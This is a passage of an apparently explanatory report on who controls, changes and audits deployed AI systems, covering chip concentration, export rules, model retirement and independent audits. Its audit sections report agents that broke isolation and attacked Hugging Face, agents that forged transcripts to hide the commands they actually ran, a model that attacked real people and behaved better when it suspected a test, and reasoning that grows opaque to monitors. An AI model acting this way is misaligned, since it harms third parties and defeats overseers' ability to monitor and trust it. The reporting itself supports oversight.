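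Further back in the supply chain, the largest supplier is often a country. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, giving gallium production a concentration index of 9,804. Gallium occurs in bauxite around the world, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover little of the gallium in it. Akimitsu therefore thinks governments could reduce this concentration by paying for new refining capacity, though that would take years.

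Electricity is a bottleneck that the index can't measure. No company has a monopoly on it, but a new US power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. A developer with plenty of money and chips may still be unable to get enough power to run the chips.

Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated layer and that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the chain. That conclusion depends on counting releases or OpenRouter's tokens. By corporate spending, the index for models is at least 3,698 on Nicolas's figures, nearly as high as for memory and well above the figure for cloud services. The cloud figure is also an imperfect measure, because it covers every use of the cloud, from payroll to video. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has said that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power for AI,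 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Even if the three were equal in size, the index would be at least 1,481. On any of these measures, the later stages of chipmaking are still much more concentrated than models or cloud services.

Companies or countries that dominate one layer of the AI supply chain can raise prices or cut off supply. If gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, tripling its price makes the chip only 0.2 percent more expensive, but nobody can make the chip without gallium. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Suppliers of finished hardware can also cut off supply, and their prices have a larger effect on the cost of AI. Servers make up about 60 percent of the total cost of owning a very large AI data centre, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites, so a 10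 percent rise in server prices would raise that cost by about 6 percent.

### Twenty developers in two countries

Akimitsu also groups the developers of frontier models by country, which raises the index from about 490 to about 5,539. Most of the increase comes from adding the developers' shares together before squaring them. Suppose 20 developers each release 5 percent of the models. The index is 20 × 5², or 500. If ten of them are American and ten Chinese, each country has 50 percent, and the index for countries is 2 × 50², or 5,000, even though no company has grown.

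The rest of the difference arises because the 490 is for 2025 and the 5,539 is for the first part of 2026. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. The squares of those two percentage shares add up to about 4,040, and the remaining 17 models could add at most about 110, so the 2025 figure to compare with 490 is roughly 4,100.

The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If one country had released 16 of them, another had released six and a third country had released one, the index would be 5,539. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it to 4,934. The evidence for a longer trend is better, since the index for countries had already risen from 2,977 in 2023 to around 4,100 in 2025.

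Both indices count each model once, regardless of how many people use it, so neither measures how much work depends on each developer. They are still useful for different questions about control. By the first index, a hospital that falls out with one developer has about 20 equal-sized alternatives. But a decision in Washington may cut it off from every American model at once, leaving it with Chinese models and the few from elsewhere.

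### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, published in December, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, and wrote the analysis mainly for European policymakers. The two questions give four scenarios:

| | Building a model takes little capital | Building a model takes great capital |
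|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: many companies catch up, and models sell like medicines whose patents have expired | *Brent Crude AI*: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can produce them |
| **Models differ** | *Specialized Frontiers*: different models lead in different fields | *Big AI*: each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last |

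The frontier view predicts Big AI, the only scenario in which Gahntz thinks the leading laboratories' high valuations make sense. The data view fits Specialized Frontiers, where general-purpose models become largely interchangeable but companies with proprietary data and close ties to an industry keep a lasting advantage in their own fields. Gahntz puts this scenario in the row where models differ, because a hospital can't replace a model trained on patients' histories with one trained on contracts.

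In Generic AI, models are interchangeable, as proponents of the data view expect, but value moves to applications and distribution. Data holders would gain only if their records made one application better than another. In Brent Crude AI, value goes to the infrastructure layer, which is the clearest version of the third answer. Cheap, similar models could therefore help data holders, app makers or cloud companies, and we can't tell which from falling prices alone.

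App makers do best when they can choose among many cheap models. They do worse if they depend on a few suppliers, or if a large technology company starts selling a competing product. A company that makes contract software might save money when model prices fall but still lose its customers to a similar feature in the word processor they already use.

### Do chip suppliers win every time?

Gahntz says that in all four scenarios "compute and chip providers always win." This is nearly true by definition in Big AI and Brent Crude AI, because the capital that keeps newcomers out goes largely to chips and data centres. In Specialized Frontiers, a hospital with its own model still needs computing power to run it.

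Generic AI is a harder test of Gahntz's claim, because the cost of training and running models falls sharply. If the cost per task falls by 90 percent and people give AI eight times as many tasks, total spending on computing falls by 20 percent. If they give it 20 times as many, spending doubles. So far customers have responded to cheaper AI by buying better models and running agents that use far more tokens, which favours Gahntz's claim. But demand may not always grow faster than efficiency.

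Chip and cloud companies might also fare differently. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit because they sell cloud services that AI developers need in growing amounts. Tse and Jiang (2026), in *The New Landscape of AI Compute*, expect frontier models to be trained in a few places, but expect the work of running models to spread across the cloud, local machines and people's own devices. A hospital that moves its letter-drafting model from a rented server to its own computer still needs a chip, but the cloud company loses a customer. The chip might also come from a different maker, since a small model doesn't need Nvidia's best chips.

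The claim is therefore more likely to hold for the chip industry as a whole than for any one supplier. It also applies more to sales than to profit, because a cloud company that builds too many data centres can lose money even as AI use keeps rising.

### Renting chips across a border

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how a government can use hardware to control AI development. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

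*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 0.2 percent of the number Meta planned to have in 2024.

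Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule counts those centres together. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies years after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

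The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

A slower schedule could widen the gap with closed models even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. Suppose every Moonshot model comes out four months behind the best closed model. It would be ten months behind by the time its successor came out if that took six months, and 16 months behind if it took a year. Customers who want an open-weight model would spend much longer with an outdated one unless another developer released something newer, and the other leading Chinese developers face the same rule.

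The forecast is uncertain because it comes from people who may want the rule relaxed, and it describes a complete loss of access. The government may grant some licences, and Moonshot could keep its rented computing power below the threshold or use Chinese chips. Restricting chips also slows only the arrival of new models. Companies can keep using existing ones, as Cursor can with its copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

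The US government exercises this control, while Nvidia may lose the sales. A company can have 86 percent of a market and still be unable to choose its customers freely. Antitrust authorities can do little about this kind of power. As Akimitsu points out, they can review a merger between cloud companies, but they can neither order a foreign government to export gallium nor create a second ASML.

### After an investment bust

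AI infrastructure costs so much that a fall in investment could change who controls it. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those that hit the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. When many American railways went bankrupt in the 1890s, bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems.

The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and has promised to pay cloud companies $15 billion a year for computing power. It relies on investors for the other $5 billion. If they lose confidence, it has to raise prices, train smaller models or sell itself. A company with large profits from search, advertising or cloud services could keep paying for its own models and buy the struggling developer cheaply. The buyer might even be a cloud company the developer owes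 money to. An early version of this happened in 2024, during a boom, when deals ended the independence of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Infrastructure owners can charge enough to capture a large part of the gains if AI makes the economy much more productive, and they may gain from consolidation after the bust if it doesn't. The benefits of earlier booms eventually spread widely, but Princeton CITP argues that the conditions for this are missing today. It sees open-weight models as a possible exception, because others could still build on them after their developers had failed.

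However, a bust would leave data centres half empty, forcing their owners to rent out chips cheaply, which would help start-ups and universities. This help might not last, because chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a railway line can carry trains for decades. A bust would also hurt any cloud company that had borrowed heavily to build, so the infrastructure owners that came out stronger would be those with other income.

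### What a chip supplier can't decide

By refusing to sell chips, a supplier can prevent a model from being built or limit how many people use it, but it can't change how the model behaves, for example by making it more cautious about drug doses. When a hospital's software uses a model to draft letters, Nvidia doesn't see the letters, doesn't write the model's instructions, and can't alter its weights. ASML is further removed, because its customers are chipmakers. The developer of a closed model can change the model's behavior, although it depends on both companies for its hardware.

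Cloud companies have more direct control than Nvidia over AI systems in use, because they run the machines and can close a customer's account. Google and Microsoft also offer models, browsers and office software, so they can combine several kinds of control that Nvidia lacks. Much of the power that people attribute to "infrastructure" belongs to these companies because they own several layers. Their share of the cloud market therefore understates their power.

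Suppliers also have less power when their customers have alternatives. Akimitsu cautions that a firm with a high market share may still be unable to raise its prices if its buyers are powerful too. Nvidia's largest customers are some of the world's richest companies, and several of them design their own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own processors, Amazon has a chip called Trainium, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. If Nvidia raised its prices far enough, more developers would go to the trouble of adapting their software to another chip.

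Google and Amazon design their own chips but still rely on TSMC to manufacture them, on the same three memory makers as Nvidia, and indirectly on ASML's machines. They can bargain with Nvidia over price, but if TSMC's factories stopped, they would lose the supply of their own chips as well as Nvidia's.

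## Who can change how a deployed AI system behaves?

The developer of a closed model decides how much anyone else can change the system. If the model is open-weight, the deployer can change nearly everything except the training done before release. Holders of proprietary data can improve a system by supplying their data or hold it back by refusing to, but the data alone gives them no power over the model.

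### Who commands each means of change

| Means | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer until release; the deployer can then train its own copy further |
| Fine-tuning | Deployer, if the developer offers it, with examples from the data holder | Deployer, with examples from the data holder |
| Built-in safeguards | Developer | Deployer, which can remove the developer's safeguards or add its own |
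| Instructions | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer |
| Documents supplied | Data holder and deployer | Data holder and deployer |
| Tools allowed | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer |
| Timing of updates and retirement | Developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Deployer |

One organisation can have two of these roles. A hospital that summarises its own patients' records is both deployer and data holder, whereas a start-up that sells such summaries needs the hospital's permission to use the records.

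Customers can fine-tune a closed model only while its developer offers the service. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models. The deployer of an open-weight model can keep training its copy whatever the developer does.

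Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they may also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and block some of them. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot change either safeguard. If it runs an open-weight model, it can retrain the model not to refuse those requests, and no classifiers run unless the hospital installs them.

Companies that deploy an AI model write their own instructions for it, but the model's developer ranks those instructions below its own rules. OpenAI has some rules that neither users nor the companies building on its models can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Anthropic may give Claude extra guidelines on matters such as medical advice and connections to other software. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the medical university UCSF, refers readers to OpenAI's documents for the rules that rank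 above everyone else's.

Documents and tools work in much the same way for both kinds of model. A model can use a blood test result only if the data holder releases it and the deployer's software passes it to the model. The deployer can let the model look up test results without letting it change a prescription.

Developers of closed models also decide when to retire them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet its schedule lists three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. The September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own service after 14 months.

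A cloud company can sometimes keep a model available longer than its developer does. Microsoft announced that it would run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, about 11 weeks longer than OpenAI will, but customers still don't choose the date.

### A hospital that summarises patient records

Suppose a hospital rents a closed model to write a one-page summary of each patient's records before an appointment. Doctors notice that the summaries often leave out a slow decline in kidney function, which affects the safe dose of many drugs. The hospital can instruct the model to report kidney results every time. It can supply two years of results as a table, so that the model doesn't have to find them in old letters, and add a tool that calculates the trend. It can also include a few corrected summaries with each request as examples. If none of this works, the hospital may want to retrain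 the model, but it can do so only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

The hospital's own records provide the facts in each summary and let the hospital test the model. Suppose it keeps 500 old cases with summaries that its doctors have corrected. When tested on these cases, the current model omits an important fact in 10, and the developer's recommended replacement does so in 30. The hospital now knows that the update would make its system worse. It can rewrite its instructions for the new model or try another supplier, but it can't keep the old model past the retirement date.

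If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can keep the better version for as long as it likes. It can also put its records to a third use by training the model on thousands of corrected summaries and keeping the resulting weights. The tests of NYU Langone's models suggested that training on hospital notes can bring real gains. The hospital can also remove refusals that interfere with its work, such as a refusal to summarise the records of a patient who took an overdose.

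But the hospital also has to do work that a closed model's developer would have done. It has to retest the model after every change, because training that fixes one fault can cause another. It has to replace any safeguard it still needs, and to judge when the old model has fallen too far behind. It can't redo the original training, so if the model learned little about rare kidney diseases, the hospital can only add to what it learned.

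### Questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model

A developer can change how a deployed AI system behaves without changing the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

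Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. If the hospital had 2,000 sessions a day and matched that average, fewer than 100 would involve the weaker model. A ward that treats poisonings would probably have a higher rate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers cover much of toxicology and virology, and that they check files and connected databases as well as the user's own words. A doctor who asks only for a summary might therefore trigger a classifier because of what is in the patient's records.

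Customers can turn off automatic switching to the weaker model, but they can't turn off the classifiers. With switching off, a request the classifiers flag gets no answer until the user edits it or picks another model. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 doesn't switch models automatically unless the customer sets that up. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a technically successful response that includes a reason for stopping. A hospital whose software didn't check for that reason could file an incomplete summary.

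Choosing a fixed version of a closed model doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the provider can change the safeguards after launch. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a time the same model could respond differently to the same question depending on where a customer rented it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, citing The Verge, reports that another safeguard could at first alter answers to questions about AI development without clearly telling users. Anthropic apologised and made that safeguard visible.

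With Fable 5, Anthropic also began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when a business customer reaches them through another company's cloud. It says it will use the data only for safety, not to train models. A hospital whose rules forbid such storage would have to use a less capable model.

Anthropic had safety reasons for all this, and it announced most of it. But a developer could use the same mechanism commercially, for example by sending a competitor's requests to a weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers already cover a narrow set of tasks in building frontier models, such as work on software for training across many machines. Anthropic lists these classifiers among its safety measures, though they also affect work a rival laboratory would want to do.

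### Replacing the model and keeping what it learned

Nadella's test is whether a firm can replace its general model without losing the expertise it has built up. The Stack noted that he proposed it days after the US government forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The hospital can easily move its documents to a new supplier, since any model can read them. It can also move its 500 test cases and corrected summaries, provided it keeps its own copies. In 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its service for running tests and its store of reusable prompts on 30 November. It advised customers to move the tests to another tool and the prompts into their own software, where they are easier to take to a new supplier.

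Instructions are easy to copy, but they may not work as well with another model. The hospital might have found by trial and error that its current model reports kidney results reliably only if the instruction comes last, and the next model might need different wording. Developers can also remove settings. In October 2026 Anthropic removed "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the new version of its programming interface and advised customers to guide the model with prompts.

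Fine-tuned weights are the hardest to move, because the developer of a closed model normally keeps them. If the hospital fine-tuned an open-weight model, it has the weights, but the changes work only with that model. To use a newer model, the hospital has to train again on the same corrected summaries, though it can choose when to do so.

The hospital can turn Nadella's test into a measurement. These invented scores are out of 100:

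| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 76 |
| With everything the hospital has added | 85 | 84 |
| Value of what the hospital has added | 15 | 8 |

The hospital loses nearly half of what it had added when it switches models. The loss is easy to miss because the new general model is better, which offsets most of it, and the system's score falls by only one point. A rival hospital that had added nothing would have gained six points from the same switch.

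According to ITPro, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wrote that designing tests for each of its products and not depending on any one model give Microsoft control over quality and cost. He said Microsoft's own MAI models now beat general frontier models in many uses with a fraction of the tokens, though he called the results early. Few hospitals could train their own replacement models, so Microsoft's success is little evidence that its customers could easily do the same.

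The test also leaves out dependence on the software around the model, including security, data governance and private tests. This dependence suits Microsoft, which wants the value to lie in that software, as Redmond Channel Partner (2026) points out. A hospital that kept all of it on Microsoft's platform could replace its model in an afternoon and still find it very hard to leave Microsoft.

### Research built on models that disappear

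The retirement of language models has already caused problems for researchers who study them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They used a language model to list the models in each paper, and the lists were 94.6 percent accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. They then checked the status of each closed model as of June 2026.

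Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8 percent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of the closed-model papers. Of these papers, 71.6 percent used at least one model that was deprecated, meaning its developer had at least announced its retirement. In 34.3 percent, at least one model had already shut down, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment through an official service.

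The 71.6 percent overstates the damage so far, because many deprecated models still work. For 1,348 papers, about 7 percent of those using closed models, every closed model they used from the three companies is gone. But the counts also miss some cases, because only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers could not fully reproduce any of 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models. Retired models were one of several reasons.

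Researchers are a special case, since they often pick a model because it is new and they want to study it. They can also use open-weight models, and nobody can retire or remotely alter a copy that runs on a researcher's own machine. More of the papers since 2023 used open-weight models (53.6 percent) than closed ones, but the median open-weight model with a known size had only 8 billion parameters, so most of these models were no substitute for a frontier model.

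A hospital mostly needs good summaries, whether or not last year's model writes them. It shares the researchers' problem only when it has to rely on old evidence. If it spent six months showing that one model was safe to use with patients, it may have to repeat much of that work when the developer withdraws the model, because the evidence is about that model.

### Who pays to make a model safer?

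Someone who can make a model safer won't necessarily do so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses who has a reason to pay for safety improvements. The theory covers everyday failures, such as toxic text or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. In the theory, one provider supplies a model to several similar, competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

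The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, each firm adds safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The provider still cares about safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

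where k is the firm's own safety training, measured in examples, and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit the firm's work less well than its own. The cost with perfect training is a, while b and β describe how much accidents add and how fast training reduces them. The firm keeps adding examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. If it reaches that point at a total of K, it chooses

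k = K − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already done more than K

For example, let K be 100 and ρ be 0.5. If the provider trains on 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider trains on 14,400, they are worth 120 and the firm adds none. Extra effort by the provider can therefore replace the firm's own, but it never lowers the total.

One provider's training helps every client, so a provider with many clients may do all the training. It may still do less than would be best for the industry. Suppose further training would cost the provider $1 million and save 20 firms $100,000 each, or $2 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider only 40 percent of those savings, it would receive $800,000, so it wouldn't do the training. The firms themselves generally do more training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with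 lower costs also takes customers from its rivals.

Tsoy finds that a firm's option to switch to an open-weight model doesn't change investment in safety, as long as the provider still makes a profit. The firm can use the option to bargain for a lower fee, but it doesn't change how much an extra safety example saves, so neither side has a reason to train more or less.

The result is different for a firm that actually switches. Tsoy assumes that the open-weight model comes with only baseline safety training, worth 1 in these units, so the firm would have to add 99 examples itself to reach its total of 100. If its old provider's training was worth 120, its system becomes less safe. If that training was worth 50, the total stays at 100, but the firm now pays for nearly all of it.

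These results come from theory, not from data on what companies do. The last one depends on how much safety training the developer of an open-weight model did before release, which may be a lot. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. But if a refusal costs a firm business, the firm may prefer to remove it, which it can do with an open-weight model but not with a closed one.

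### Powers from data and powers from the model

An older hospital might have 20 years of well-kept records and rent a closed model, while a new hospital has almost no records and runs an open-weight one. The older hospital can give its system more facts, catch errors that the new one would miss, and refuse to share its records with a developer that wants them. But if the developer tightens a safeguard or retires the model, the older hospital can only adapt or stop using the developer's models. The new hospital can keep its model unchanged or retrain it whenever it wants, though it has little data for training it and few past cases for testing whether the training helped.

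Whoever can modify the weights and run the model decides what it refuses, which version is in use and when it changes. Holders of proprietary data have power over what a system knows about their field and can judge how well it works, but they gain a say in those decisions only if they also run their own model, or if a developer wants their data or business enough to change a model for them.

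## Who can audit a deployed AI system?

Outsiders can find out how a closed model was made only if its developer lets them. Anyone who wants to study the model's effects on people needs access to records, which hospitals and other holders can refuse. Anyone with an account can test some of the model's capabilities, but more thorough tests require the developer's help.

| Question | Access an auditor needs | Who can grant it for a closed model |
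|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | Queries, preferably with safeguards off, and the weights for stronger tests | Anyone can buy basic access; the developer controls the rest |
| How did the developer make it? | Training data, code, earlier versions of the model, staff | Developer |
| What does it do to people in use? | Records of real use and of what happened afterwards | Deployer and data holder; developer for its own logs |

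An auditor checking whether a hospital's AI-written summaries are safe can send the model 500 invented patient records and count the omissions. If the model leaves out slow declines in kidney function, this test won't show why. The cause might be training that rewarded short answers. The test also won't show whether doctors notice the omissions and look up the results themselves, in which case few patients would come to harm.

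### Why queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors send queries and see only the answers. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and the calculations inside the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

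An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has merely learned to refuse.

An auditor who sends only ordinary requests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. An auditor who sends 10,000 requests has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a dangerous answer, while a hospital that makes 2,000 requests a day would get one about every 50 days. White-box access helps the auditor search for requests that trigger dangerous answers, and the hospital's logs contain those that have already occurred.

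*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for every kind of model and provides evidence about the system itself rather than the developer's description of it. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum for any audit can still be too little for a rigorous one.

Auditors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which developers of closed models often hide from customers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on queries. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which of that information METR could publish.

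This access is useful only while models reason in readable text. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how changes to its Astra model, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight. Recurrence can let a model do more of its work in internal numbers that people can't read as words. According to the senator's questions, OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor.

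### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. They planned to stay two days but worked there for six, partly because their first data sets were incomplete.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how a program would score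 them, not to steal the answers. An auditor who could only query the agents could hardly have established any of this.

The investigators also had to check whether the records were accurate. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

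The investigators checked whether OpenAI had supplied most of the relevant transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They couldn't read it all, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

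OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The dates it chose excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The causes of the behaviour in training were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

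METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free AI credits. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Office of Senator Blumenthal later asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests.

METR also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR could read what the agents had done but couldn't test what they would have done under different instructions.

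### Replaying an incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did run such tests after an incident of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The model responsible was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

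In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI describes replaying the scenario with different instructions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were being tested, so some of their better behaviour might disappear in real use.

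A replay like this is possible only if the developer keeps the model available and permits testing without the usual safeguards. It can show which instructions change a model's behaviour, but not which part of training produced it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

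### Evaluators inside the company

Casper also co-wrote GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), which recommends giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The argument has changed since 2024 because developers now use powerful models internally, and tests of a public product can't reveal the risks of that use.

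OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will be able to sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and alerts from monitoring systems. This access could help answer the kind of question about training that the Hugging Face investigation left out.

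Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal that they were doing so.

Assessors still have less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen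 its relationships with assessors.

Evaluators who rely on employees also need those employees to feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

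OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Its statement didn't specify the violations. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be cautious with outside evaluators.

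### What developers publish

Most customers will never see a developer's internal work, so they depend on what it publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the disclosures of 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about the data used to build their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that all 13 disclosed little or nothing about their models' environmental and social effects.

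A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four companies that sell to businesses scored about five times as high, on average, as the other nine on disclosing what goes into making a model. Business customers may be better at demanding answers, although four companies are too few to establish that.

The index scores measure public disclosure, so a company can score poorly while giving selected auditors deep access, or score well for statements that no outsider has checked. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports to the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

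### What open weights leave hidden

With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a white-box test without asking permission. An auditor can also repeat the test years later on the same model.

A model's weights don't reveal what the developer trained it on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has been more open, releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

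The weights also don't show how people use the model. The developer of a closed model can keep logs from thousands of customers in one place. If a hundred hospitals run their own copies of an open-weight model, each has only its own logs, and an auditor looking for a rare failure may have to ask all hundred for their logs.

An audit of the published weights also doesn't cover a copy that a deployer has changed. AISI found that filtering training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

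### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

People who hold records of outcomes can check a system even if its seller reveals nothing about how it works. Epic, the company that runs the Cosmos database, also sells software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using the software, but outsiders had published little evidence of its accuracy.

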